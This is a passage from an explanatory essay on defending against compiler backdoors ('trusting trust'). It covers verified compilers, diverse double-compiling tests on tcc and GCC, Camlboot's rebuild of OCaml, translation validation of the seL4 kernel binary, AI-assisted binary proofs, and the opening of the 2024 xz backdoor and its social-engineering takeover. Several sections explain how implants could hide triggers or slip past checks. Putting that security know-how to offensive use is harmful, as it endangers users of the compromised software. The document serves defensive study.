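CompCert's developers could not use the bootstrap test to look for this problem, since CompCert compiles C but is not written in C. This also makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because the corrupt CompCert never has to reproduce itself. The self-copying part can stay in the OCaml compiler, which is self-hosting. But the attacker has to plan across the OCaml compiler, CompCert and the C program that is the real target. CompCert is still a good defence against accidental errors, because an accidental fault in OCaml is unlikely to make CompCert produce wrong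 code that looks normal.

Extraction is a separate weak point. Myreen recalls that CakeML began as a reaction to extraction tools. Around 2012, people would prove a function correct in a prover and then have the prover print it as ML or Haskell code, with no theorem that the code behaved like the function. The project's first response was the tool that generates P.

In 2024, Yannick Forster, Matthieu Sozeau and Nicolas Tabareau presented something similar for Coq, an extraction tool that they had written and proved correct in Coq itself. The proof covers the translation into Malfunction, a language close to one that the OCaml compiler uses internally. The rest of the OCaml compiler still turns that output into machine code, so a backdoor there would survive. They also found that some extracted programs can misbehave or crash when unverified OCaml code interacts with them.

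Users of Isabelle, another prover, can avoid the OCaml compiler. Myreen describes a mostly verified code generator, by Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow, that translates Isabelle functions into CakeML. HOL4 can then compile the result inside its logic. The two provers need the same definition of CakeML, and a tool called Lem generates a version for each from a common source. Anyone who relies on the whole chain has to trust that the two versions agree.

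## Diverse double-compiling: checking a compiler with a second compiler

Most compilers, including GCC and OCaml, have no proof of correctness, so CakeML's method doesn't work for them. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) is another way to check a compiler's binary. The tester rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source, starting from a different compiler, and compares the result with the suspect binary.

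Henry Spencer posted a few sentences describing the idea in 1998 but did not develop it. David A. Wheeler named it and developed it in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

### The procedure

Let A be the suspect binary and S its source. The developers say that they built A by having the compiler compile itself. The tester also needs T, a trusted compiler from somewhere else that can compile S. With m(S) again standing for the output of a binary m on S, the procedure is:

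```
Control:   check that A(S) = A
Stage 1:   B1 = T(S)
Stage 2:   B2 = B1(S)
Result:    compare B2 with A, bit for bit
```

The control shows whether the tester can repeat the developers' build. If it fails, the tester may be missing a detail, such as a compiler option.

Suppose A is a toy compiler called Ash and T is another called Birch. Both compile a small language that has a statement "double x". Ash's source defines the translation of this statement as the instruction ADD x x, while Birch translates it into MUL x 2. Ash's own source uses "double" once.

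| Binary | Origin | Instruction inside it | What it writes for "double" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Birch compiles Ash's source | MUL | ADD |
| B2 | B1 compiles Ash's source | ADD | ADD |
| Clean Ash | Clean Ash compiles Ash's source | ADD | ADD |
| Corrupt Ash | Corrupt Ash compiles Ash's source | ADD, plus an implant | ADD |

B1 differs from clean Ash because Birch selected the instructions inside it. But B1 compiles code by Ash's rules, because Ash's source specifies those rules. When B1 and clean Ash compile the same source, they both emit ADD, and their outputs are identical.

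Corrupt Ash also adds a backdoor to login and copies its implant into each new Ash, so it passes the control. Neither Birch nor Ash's source contains the implant, so B1 and B2 don't contain it either. B2 is identical to clean Ash, so the comparison with corrupt Ash fails, and the tester can start looking at the extra bytes.

Clean Ash and corrupt Ash both reproduce themselves from the same source, so both pass the bootstrap test. DDC detects the corruption because bootstrapping from Birch produces clean Ash, while bootstrapping from corrupt Ash always produces corrupt Ash.

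DDC does not require that two different compilers produce the same output, though Wheeler complains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that people keep thinking it does. T can even generate code for a different kind of processor, provided the tester has a machine that can run B1.

If the developers built A with an older version of the compiler, called its parent, the tester first compiles the parent's source with T, then uses the result to compile A's source.

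### What a match or a mismatch proves

Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover, Prover9, to find three proofs, and a separate program checked them. The main proof is about a match. For a compiler that compiles itself, it goes like this:

1. T translates S accurately, so B1 does exactly what S specifies.
2. S specifies a compiler that translates S accurately. B1 therefore translates S accurately, and B2 does exactly what S specifies.
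3. If A is identical to B2, A also does exactly what S specifies.

"Exactly" rules out additional behaviour as well as wrong behaviour, so A can't contain an implant that is missing from S.

This argument doesn't require the compiler to be deterministic, that is, to always give the same output for the same input. Determinism matters when A and B2 differ, because another of the proofs shows that they must be identical if the compiler is deterministic, S doesn't depend on anything its language leaves unspecified, and the developers built A from the stated source in the stated way. The remaining proof shows that the binary that built A is faithful to its own source if an accurate compiler produced it.

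A mismatch therefore means at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which. Somebody may have sabotaged A, or the tester may have used the wrong compiler option. A harmless binary can also fail the check, for instance if someone has added instructions that do nothing.

The logic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in justifying the assumption that T translates S accurately. T can have bugs, and even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this one translation. If T is an ordinary compiler, the tester has to rely on evidence, and Wheeler compares the result to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. He suggests using a verified compiler as T where one is available. It might produce slow code, but that hardly matters because T only has to compile one program.

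The comparison must also be trustworthy, because a corrupt operating system could show the tester a clean file and run a different one. Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk.

### Tests on four compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the trusted compiler. GCC had also compiled the earliest version of tcc in the chain that led to the suspect compiler, so the test could show that the procedure works but was unlikely to catch an implant that came from GCC.

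The binaries didn't match at first, and Wheeler traced the difference to two ordinary defects. One was in the way tcc stores constants. It uses one byte for a number between −128 and 127, and four bytes otherwise. To decide, it cuts the number down to 8 bits, expands it to 32 bits again and checks whether it has changed. This is what happens to −36, in hexadecimal:

```
original number              FF FF FF DC
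cut to 8 bits                         DC
expanded correctly           FF FF FF DC    unchanged: use one byte
expanded with the defect     00 00 00 DC    changed: use four bytes
```

GCC compiled the expansion correctly, but tcc 0.9.22 did not. As a result, a tcc compiled by GCC produced a three-byte instruction where a tcc compiled by itself produced a six-byte one. Both instructions do the same thing, so users would not have noticed. The defect was already on tcc's list of known problems, but Wheeler learned this only after much work.

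The other defect was that tcc reserved 12 bytes for certain floating-point constants but filled in only 10, leaving whatever happened to be in memory in the other two. For the constant 0.0, a tcc built by GCC wrote C9 as the last byte, while a tcc built by itself wrote 00. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both defects, the binaries matched.

**Goerigk's Lisp compilers.** To test DDC on a real implant, Wheeler translated Goerigk's correct compiler and its corrupted counterpart into Common Lisp, so that GNU Clisp, an ordinary Lisp system, could act as the trusted compiler. The DDC result was identical to the correct binary and differed from the corrupted one. The corrupted binary had about 270 extra lines, including the source of the login program and of the compiler itself. An inspector would quickly see that something was wrong, because a compiler has no reason to look for a login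 program.

Wheeler wanted to show that DDC also works on a large compiler, GCC. A colleague tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. Even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, he could not rebuild the binary exactly, because the distribution had not recorded enough about how its developers had built it. Wheeler then built his own GCC binary to test. He compiled GCC 3.0.4 with Fedora's newer GCC, then compiled the same source again with the resulting compiler. He chose this old version partly because his trusted compiler, Intel's icc, could not easily compile several newer ones.

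The binaries differed again. One cause was that GCC stores the full path of its build directory in the finished file, so both builds had to use the same path. Another cause took far longer to find. According to GCC's documentation, the last stages of the build recompiled everything, but the build actually copied a library called libiberty from one stage to the next, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two compilers. Once Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, the results matched bit for bit.

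This match is good evidence that Fedora's GCC had not put an implant into the C compiler of GCC 3.0.4. Wheeler left the assembler, the linker and the other helper programs out of the check, and they could have altered both sides of the comparison in the same way. He also didn't test a binary that people had been using.

All the mismatches in the tcc and GCC tests had innocent causes. DDC is very sensitive, which makes an implant hard to hide, but a tester may have to spend a long time investigating harmless differences. A tester who gives up and dismisses a mismatch as "probably a build problem" could miss a real attack.

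### Why not just use the trusted compiler?

Wheeler argues that checking A is useful even if T is trustworthy, because T may be slow, expensive or unable to compile most programs. More importantly, anyone who used T for everything would depend completely on T. With DDC, an attacker has to corrupt both A and T, and in a way that produces the same bytes. The tester can also choose T after the attack, or write a compiler and keep it secret. Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one weak point, but here they would have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose.

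Most users would never have to run DDC themselves. An organisation they trust could do it and publish the hashes of the matching source and binary.

The tester still has to get T from somewhere. A reader commenting on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022) suggested writing a trivial C compiler, using it to build a very old GCC, and working up from there. Another reader objected that this is just Thompson's advice to build everything yourself. The objection has some merit, but one person or group can do this work and many others can then check the result.

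Two compilers might also share a mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in experiments that programs written independently to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts that DDC would miss an identical error in both compilers. But a self-copying backdoor takes clever and deliberate programming, so two teams are very unlikely to produce the same one by accident.

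### Common ancestors and operating systems

The same backdoor could still get into both compilers if they have a common ancestor. Suppose an old compiler built both Ash and Birch, and planted a backdoor in each that recognises Ash's source. B1 and B2 would then contain the backdoor, and B2 would match the corrupt Ash. Wheeler therefore recommends a T that shares no code with A and that no version of A has ever compiled.

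He also suggests using a T much older than A, because T's authors could hardly have prepared an attack on a compiler that didn't exist yet. The tester must be sure that the old copy is genuine, ideally by using the original disks. The tester can also rename variables and reorder statements in S before T compiles it, in the hope that a hidden implant no longer recognises the text.

An implant may not need to recognise any source code. In the forum thread *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, one participant argued that an old implant could not recognise a future compiler. Another replied that there are countless programming languages but only a few common kinds of processor, so an implant could detect any program that writes x86 machine code to a file and add itself to that file. It would then infect compilers written after it, though it might occasionally corrupt an image file that resembled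 machine code.

This seems to me the more serious problem, because such an implant could be in the operating system. If A's developers and the tester used the same corrupt system, the implant could infect A and B2 identically. Running DDC on a different operating system and processor would help, since the tester's system would probably not have the same implant. One can even do without an existing operating system. On a mailing list about bootstrapping, HW42 (2023) quotes a message in which Andrius Štikonas points out that one can start from a kernel of about 200 bytes, although one still has to trust the firmware and the hardware.

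Wheeler thinks DDC could also be applied to hardware. The main technical obstacle is that it is hard to tell whether two chips are equal, and chip designers often aren't allowed to know exactly what the manufacturer puts on the chip.

### Malicious source code

A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a backdoor, A should contain it too, and DDC will report a match. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. DDC typically could not detect such behaviour. Someone has to read the source to find it, and some programmers are good at making malicious code look innocent.

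An attacker can also put the backdoor into the source for only one release. Suppose that Ash 2's source contains an implant, that its authors remove it from Ash 3's source, and that they build Ash 3 with Ash 2. A tester who follows the same history will get a match:

```
Birch compiles Ash 2's source          →  Ash 2 with the implant
that Ash 2 compiles Ash 3's source     →  Ash 3 with the implant
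official Ash 3                         =  Ash 3 with the implant
```

The proof assumes that the parent's source describes an accurate compiler, and Ash 2's source does not, so this case does not contradict the proof. But a tester who reads only Ash 3's source would be misled. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack, and the tester can catch it only by also reviewing the parent's source. If the compiler was built with itself, there is only one source to read.

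### Camlboot's check of OCaml

The OCaml compiler comes with ready-made binaries of itself and of ocamllex, a tool that helps to build it. Both binaries are bytecode, which a C program called ocamlrun interprets. No other compiler could compile OCaml's source, so Courant, Lepiller and Scherer had to write a trusted one before they could check the binaries. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes their project, Camlboot.

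They kept the work small by dividing it in two. One part, interp, is an interpreter that can run almost any OCaml program. It has about 3,000 lines and is written in a small subset of OCaml that they call MiniML. The other part, minicomp, is a compiler for MiniML, written in about 3,300 lines of Scheme, a simple dialect of Lisp. Each part took about four weeks of one person's time. Neither part needed a type checker, because ignoring an OCaml program's types doesn't change how it behaves.

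The rebuild then goes as follows:

1. GCC builds ocamlrun from its C source.
2. minicomp compiles interp to bytecode.
3. interp runs the source of ocamlopt, the OCaml compiler that produces machine code, and uses it to compile interp again. This gives a faster interp.
4. The faster interp runs ocamlopt's source again and uses it to compile ocamlc, the OCaml compiler that produces bytecode.
5. This ocamlc compiles its own source, and the result should be identical to the binary that comes with OCaml.

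The team would have preferred to run ocamlc's source in step 3, since it is much simpler. But ocamlc saves some of its tables with a built-in OCaml function that copies data as it is laid out in memory, and interp lays out its data differently. The resulting files would have crashed ocamlrun.

Running the compiler this way is extremely slow. On one test, the normal OCaml compiler was 27,500 times as fast as the same compiler running in the first version of interp. The team's first complete build took about 30 hours, compared with less than two minutes for OCaml's ordinary build. Step 3 and some improvements to minicomp reduced the 30 hours to 14, and running parts of the build in parallel reduced it to under four.

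The binaries for OCaml 4.07.1 matched bit for bit. Courant and colleagues say that this proves the absence of a trusting-trust attack like Thompson's. That claim is a little too strong, because they started from ready-made binaries of GCC and of Guile, a Scheme system, and GCC also built ocamlrun for both sides of the comparison. A participant in *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml* says that one must also trust the linker and the operating system, and that one copy of Camlboot contains a large machine-generated table that no person could review.

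Even so, an attacker would have needed to prepare GCC, Guile or the system underneath them to attack OCaml through a compiler that didn't exist yet. This makes the corrupt OCaml compiler that could defeat CompCert much less likely, at least for people who build version 4.07.1 from these binaries. Versions from 4.08 on are harder to check because they use Menhir, a tool that is itself written in OCaml.

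### Other uses

Developers have also used DDC on the C compiler of GNU Mes, a small system from which people can build much larger toolchains. According to Wheeler, they rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary every time. He considers this the first public use of DDC on a binary, apart from his own tests. But he notes that three versions of GCC are not very diverse and that the distributions share many components.

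The *trust chain* project goes further in this respect. It builds its compiler in nine steps from a small hand-typed program. The second build uses GCC, which shares no ancestor with that chain. Wheeler also lists Laurent Huberdeau's January 2026 C toolchain, which starts from a Unix command shell. This toolchain might make a good trusted compiler because it is so unlike GCC.

With more than one trusted compiler, DDC can also help identify which compiler caused a mismatch. If Birch and a third compiler, Cedar, both lead to the same B2 but Ash does not, Ash is the likely source. Skrimstad developed this variant in a 2018 thesis and used it to detect a self-copying attack on the Go compiler.

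The most useful change might be to run DDC automatically. Christensen's *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment* sets out to do this for tcc in a routine build. Developers who ran DDC for every release would still have the details of each build at hand, whereas Wheeler's colleague tried and failed to reconstruct them for Fedora's GCC.

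## Proving the machine code of the seL4 kernel

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler so that people can rely on whatever it produces. If only one program matters, it may be easier to check the compiled version of that program instead. Translation validation does this with a tool that tries to prove, after each compilation, that the output behaves as the input does. The tool never examines the compiler, so it makes no difference whether a fault comes from a bug, an implant in the compiler's binary or a backdoor in its source.

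The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 9,500 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. A kernel has full control of the machine, and seL4 uses that control to isolate the programs running on it. Its developers had proved in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that the C code meets an abstract specification, but they still had to trust GCC to compile it. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proof to a binary from an unmodified GCC (*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*). They had also tried CompCert, but it interprets C differently from seL4's proofs, and its own proof is in a different prover.

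### Turning C and machine code into graphs

C has types, structures and named variables, while ARM machine code has only registers and one large memory. To compare them, the team translated both into a simple language in which every function is a graph. Each node sets some variables, chooses between two next nodes, or calls another function. A run ends at one of two special nodes, Ret for a normal return or Err for an error.

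The translation of the C code into a graph starts from the Isabelle model of the source that seL4's existing proofs use. It turns pointers into 32-bit numbers and structure fields into offsets from an address. The C standard forbids certain operations, such as following a null pointer, and lets a compiler produce any code for a program that performs them. The graph therefore has a test before each risky operation, which leads to Err if the program breaks the rule. The earlier proofs had shown that the verified code never breaks these rules, so the comparison can assume that the C graph never reaches Err.

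Since both proofs use the same model, nobody has to trust the program that translated the C into Isabelle. If the program mistranslated the source, either the binary still matches the model and so has the properties proved about the model, or the comparison fails.

**The binary side** uses a decompiler that Magnus Myreen wrote in HOL4, the prover behind CakeML. It relies on a detailed model of ARM's instructions, which its authors had tested extensively against real chips. One of the paper's examples is a function that averages two unsigned 32-bit numbers:

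```
uint avg (uint i, uint j) { return (i + j) / 2; }
```

GCC compiles it into three instructions:

```
e0810000   add r0, r1, r0    put r1 + r0 in r0
e1a000a0   lsr r0, r0, #1    shift r0 right by one bit
e12fff1e   bx lr             return to the caller
```

The decompiler works from the hexadecimal numbers on the left. For each of the three instructions, HOL4 proves a theorem about its effect on the processor, then combines these into a single theorem. This theorem says that if these numbers are in memory at address p, and the processor starts there with i and j in registers 0 and 1, it will reach the return address with (i + j) >> 1 in register 0. The decompiler extracts the formula from this theorem, and another step turns it into a graph.

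Functions with many arguments are harder. On ARM, the first four arguments go into registers and the rest onto the stack, which is part of memory. The C model doesn't put arguments or local variables in memory, so the decompiler has to work out which instructions use the stack and treat it as separate from other memory. This is feasible because seL4's verified C code never takes the address of a local variable.

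### One function as a query

An SMT solver is a program that takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. For avg, the query is essentially this:

```
unknowns          i, j, r0, r1     (32-bit numbers)
same inputs       r0 = i  and  r1 = j
C result          c = (i + j) / 2
binary result     b = (r1 + r0) >> 1
they differ       c ≠ b
```

No values satisfy all of these lines, because shifting an unsigned number right by one bit is the same as halving it and rounding down. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", that result covers all 2^64 pairs of inputs. The full query also checks that both versions leave memory in the same state and that the binary preserves the registers its caller relies on.

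The function does not always compute the average correctly. If i and j are both 2^31, their sum wraps around to 0 and the function returns 0. The binary has the same error, so the comparison succeeds, and only a proof about the source would catch it.

If a corrupt GCC made avg return 0 whenever i is 3,735,928,559, the binary's result would become "if r0 = 3,735,928,559 then 0, else (r1 + r0) >> 1". The solver could then return that value of i and, say, j = 1 as a counterexample. Random tests would almost certainly miss this trigger, but the number appears in the solver's formula.

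An attacker could hide the trigger by having the implant compute a cryptographic hash of its input and compare the hash with a fixed value. The solver would probably never find a matching input, but it could not prove that none exists, so it would run out of time and the function would remain unproved.

### Calls and loops

If a function branches, the tool describes each variable with an "if" expression, as in the corrupt avg above. Calls to other functions need a different approach, because copying every called function into its caller would soon make the formula enormous. Suppose foo calls bar. The tool gives the result of bar a new name on each side, x for the C and y for the binary, and tells the solver only this:

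```
if  x_before = y_before   then   x_after = y_after
```

The separate comparison of bar has to prove that both versions of bar return the same result for the same input. If GCC puts a backdoor in bar, the comparison of foo still succeeds and only the comparison of bar fails. An unchecked function therefore weakens the guarantee for every function that calls it.

GCC sometimes merges a function into its caller or creates a new one, so a function in the source code or the machine code may have no counterpart in the other. In these cases the tool copies the function's body into its caller.

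A loop with a small fixed limit is fairly easy. If it runs four times, the solver proves that a fifth pass is impossible, and the tool writes out the four passes one after another. If the number of passes depends on the input, the tool needs a proof by induction. Take a loop that adds up the numbers in an array a. The C code might count items with an index i, while the binary keeps the address p of the next item. Each item takes four bytes, so at the start of every pass:

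```
p = a + 4 × i    and    r0 = total
```

The solver first proves that this relation holds at the start. It then proves that if the relation holds before a pass, it also holds before the next one. Finally, it proves that the two loops stop at the same point and that the results agree. None of these queries contains a loop.

### Searching for the proof and checking it

GCC doesn't report how it transformed a loop, so the tool has to find the relation by trying candidates. For 33 of the 43 loops in the 2013 work, the first candidate that passed a quick test was enough. The other ten took 15 attempts on average and 84 at most.

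The search writes its findings into a proof script, and a separate phase turns the script into queries for the solver. If the script had p = a + 8 × i, the relation would hold at the start but not before the second pass, so the check would fail. A bug in the search can therefore prevent a proof but shouldn't produce a false one. For this reason, Spinale (2025) labels the search phase "Untrusted" in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*.

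The 2013 tool did not fully achieve this separation. The two phases shared some code, and the checker assumed that the search had copied function bodies correctly. The step that turns decompiled functions into graphs had no proof. The checker also relies on the SMT solvers, which are large programs and may have bugs.

One way to reduce this trust is to repeat the check inside a theorem prover. Sewell tried this in Isabelle in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) but could not complete the example proof. His thesis, *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems* (2017), confirmed that the method's basic rules of reasoning are sound. It also notes that no single prover contains the whole theorem, whose parts come from Isabelle, HOL4 and the comparison tool and fit together logically.

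### How much of the kernel it covers

The results depend heavily on how much GCC optimises. The setting -O1 asks for modest optimisation and -O2 for more. These figures are for 32-bit ARM:

| | 2013, -O1 | 2013, -O2 | 2017, -O1 | 2017, -O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions proved | 234 | 145 | 268 | 255 |
| Failures | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Functions left out | 26 | 62 | 16 | 16 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44.5 hours | 106 hours |

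In 2013, the team could cover all the previously verified C functions only at -O1, which made system calls 15–20% slower than seL4's standard setting, -O2. At -O2, GCC rearranged loops so much that the tool often could not match them. GCC also copied hardware operations, which the proof doesn't cover, into many more functions.

By 2017, Sewell had almost closed this gap. He knew how to fix two of the three remaining failures, and the third involved a solver timeout. But he had no good way to handle -Os, the setting for small binaries, because it made GCC create 96 specialised copies of functions, and these copies might not follow the usual rules for passing arguments.

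The computing time is small compared with the original seL4 proof, which took roughly 20 person-years according to Zhang (2026). But the method also took human work. The team had to change some of seL4's source, for instance to remove unused bytes between the fields of structures. Sewell worked for seven weeks on a single mismatch between GCC and the earlier proofs. When C code uses p[42], GCC may assume that p and p[42] belong to the same array, but the seL4 proofs had never shown that such an array existed. Adding this fact to the proofs meant changing thousands of lines.

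The 2013 work found no real compiler errors, only small differences of this kind in how C was interpreted. They still matter because even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can rely on a false assumption and produce a binary that does something the proof rules out.

### What a malicious GCC could still do

If GCC changes the behaviour of a covered function, the comparison fails. Someone then has to treat that failure as a possible attack, as with a mismatch in diverse double-compiling. The solver timeout in Sewell's last run almost certainly had no malicious cause, but a well-hidden trigger could cause a failure that would look much the same.

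An attacker can also target code outside the proof. The slides about this work, *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018), list six things that seL4's proof assumed were correct: the C compiler, assembly code, the hardware, hardware management, boot code and virtual memory. Their work removes only the compiler from the list. A corrupt assembler could put a backdoor in one of the assembly routines, and the tool would skip that routine because there is no C function to compare it with.

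The 2013 tool compared most of the kernel's boot functions with their C source, but nobody had proved that this source meets a specification or obeys the rules of C. Sewell later found the expression 0xf << 28 in a boot function. In C, 0xf (15) is a signed number, and shifting it by 28 bits gives 4,026,531,840, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number. The C standard forbids this, so the function's C graph always reached Err. The comparison assumes that it never does. The solver can prove anything from a false assumption, so the tool would have accepted any binary for that function, including one with a backdoor.

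Sewell found the line because he had added a check that the assumptions about a function can all be true together. The fix was to write 0xful, which makes the number unsigned. But the check only detects functions that break the rules on every input. If a boot function breaks them on one input, a corrupt compiler could add a backdoor that runs only on that input. In a verified function, the source proof shows that such an input never occurs.

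Boot code is an attractive target because it runs first, has full control of the machine, and could overwrite the verified functions in memory. The theorem assumes that the right bytes are in memory at the start. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Daniel Schwyn proposes moving many of the kernel's boot-time decisions into a separate program. This would separate verified and unverified code more clearly, but users would still have to trust the program that runs first.

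**Reading the file** gives an attacker another opportunity. HOL4 gets the machine code as a list of hexadecimal numbers, and Sewell and colleagues say users must trust the step that extracts this list from the executable. A rigged tool, like the disassembler in Wheeler's doubtful story about Thompson, could give HOL4 the numbers of a clean kernel while the file on disk contained a backdoor.

A corrupt GCC could compile the SMT solver so that it returns "unsatisfiable" for one particular query, much like the corrupt prover that Kumar worried about. Sewell ran up to five solvers in parallel on difficult problems, though apparently for speed and not as a cross-check. Requiring the same result from several solvers, on machines with different toolchains, would make this attack much harder.

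The theorem covers only the binary file that was checked. If a later step such as strip changes that file, the theorem no longer applies, so the check should come last, and users should compare their kernel's hash with that of the checked file. Recompiling the same source with a newer GCC also produces a different binary, which has to be checked again.

A matching binary can still leak information through its running time or power use, because the comparison covers only results and the contents of memory. The GCC optimisation that recombined two shares of a secret would have passed the comparison, since every output was correct.

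### The state of the seL4 tools

The comparison tool fell out of date as seL4 and GCC changed. At the seL4 Summit in September 2025, Spinale listed the work needed to restore it. His company, Colias Group, was rewriting it with money from the seL4 Foundation, and had finished the new checker but not the search phase. He also hoped to support -O2 and AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture.

The status note in Colias Group's *seL4 Binary Verification*, the rewrite's project page, had not changed by mid-2026. The new tool could check proof scripts, but the old tool still had to find them. The developers check that the two tools agree by comparing their intermediate results, including the exact text of the solver queries. Spinale's abstract for the 2026 summit describes the project as an effort to strengthen, extend and generalise the original tools, and does not announce a finished search phase.

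The proofs about seL4's C code have advanced faster than those about its machine code. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains many of seL4's proofs, completed the proof that the C code of the AArch64 version prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. A month earlier, Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, listed binary-level proofs only for 32-bit ARM and RISC-V, and listed unverified initialisation code as a current limitation. Users of seL4 on AArch64 therefore have strong guarantees about the C code but still have to trust their compiler.

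AI has started to help with the Isabelle proofs. Zhang describes AutoReal, a prover based on a language model, which proved about 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. This could make source proofs easier to maintain, but it does not replace the missing search phase. In principle an AI system could do that search too, because a wrong loop relation would fail the check.

### Proofs that start from the object code

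Translation validation suits seL4 because its developers already had a large proof about the kernel's C code. The developers of s2n-bignum, Amazon's cryptographic arithmetic library, write each routine in assembly language for 64-bit ARM or x86 processors rather than in C. John Harrison and his colleagues then prove the routine correct in the theorem prover HOL Light.

These proofs are about object code, the machine code that the assembler produces before linking. The proof script reads the object file and stops if its bytes differ from those in the theorem. For a routine that adds two large numbers x and y and keeps the lowest k 64-bit words of the sum, the theorem is roughly:

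```
If     these bytes are in memory at address pc,
       the processor starts there with the right arguments,
       and the output area does not overlap the code,
then   the processor reaches the end of the routine,
       the output area contains (x + y) mod 2^(64k),
       and only certain registers and memory areas have changed.
```

The last line rules out a routine that computes the right sum but also copies a secret key elsewhere in memory. If a corrupt assembler adds an instruction that copies the key, the bytes no longer match those in the theorem. If a developer then updates the bytes in the theorem without noticing the added instruction, the proof fails.

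The theorem covers a routine's own bytes, not the program that calls it. That program usually comes from an ordinary compiler, and the compiler or linker could make it pass the wrong arguments or call something else. Writing everything in assembly would avoid the compiler but be impractical for most software. Arithmetic routines suit this approach because they are short, their speed matters and a simple formula can specify them.

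Until recently, the human work required also limited such proofs to small pieces of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. These proofs remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, but they could still miss a backdoor that violates none of the chosen properties. The seL4 comparison is stricter in this respect, because the binary of a covered function must give the same results as the C code in every case that the rules of C allow.

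Another project from that month covers more of the code that runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a Linux process running a complete 64-bit x86 program, including its linked standard C library. The team used AI models guided by human experts. Because the proof is about the linked program, a linker that redirected a call would change the code being verified.

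In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues) proved security properties of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messenger, at the level of AArch64 machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. Lean's kernel checks every proof against a specification that the team has approved, so nobody has to trust the agents, just as nobody has to trust seL4's search phase. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model.

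According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a test program built around the library's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. The Signal app on a phone contains a separately compiled copy of the library, so a corrupt compiler could put a backdoor in that copy alone.

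## The xz backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on nearly every Linux system. In February 2024, one of the project's two maintainers released a version with a hidden backdoor. The build passed GCC more than the source code that people could read, and GCC translated it all correctly, so the attack did not need a corrupt compiler. On some Linux distributions, the backdoor let the attackers run any command on a server that accepted remote logins, without logging in. About five weeks later, a programmer found it while investigating why his logins had become slow.

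### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the tools in his spare time. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021, adding a settings file for text editors. The next patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which always give the same binary from the same source. The patches that followed look harmless even in hindsight.

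In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

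Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks somebody created them for this purpose. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and found no direct link between the accounts.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly. Cox dates the first release that Jia Tan built to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Jia Tan also created the project's GitHub organisation and later moved its website to GitHub. Collin writes on his page about the incident, *xz backdoor*, that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored release tarballs. The signatures were valid, and the attackers did not need to steal a maintainer's key or password.

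Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was useful. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits in 2.6 years, and most of the other contributions were documentation and translations. They conclude that such an attacker is very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues discuss remedies such as requiring a second person to approve each change, checking the identity of new maintainers and paying the existing ones. They point out that people can steal or lend identities, and that revealing them could endanger developers of privacy software in some countries. A second reviewer of repository changes would not have seen the file that activated the backdoor, because Jia Tan never put it in the repository.

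Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. According to Datadog Security Labs' *The XZ Utils backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024), the consensus is that a state probably sponsored the operation, though much about it remains unknown.

### Two releases and a slow login

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian added this version to unstable, its development version, two days later. Jia Tan also wrote to a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40.

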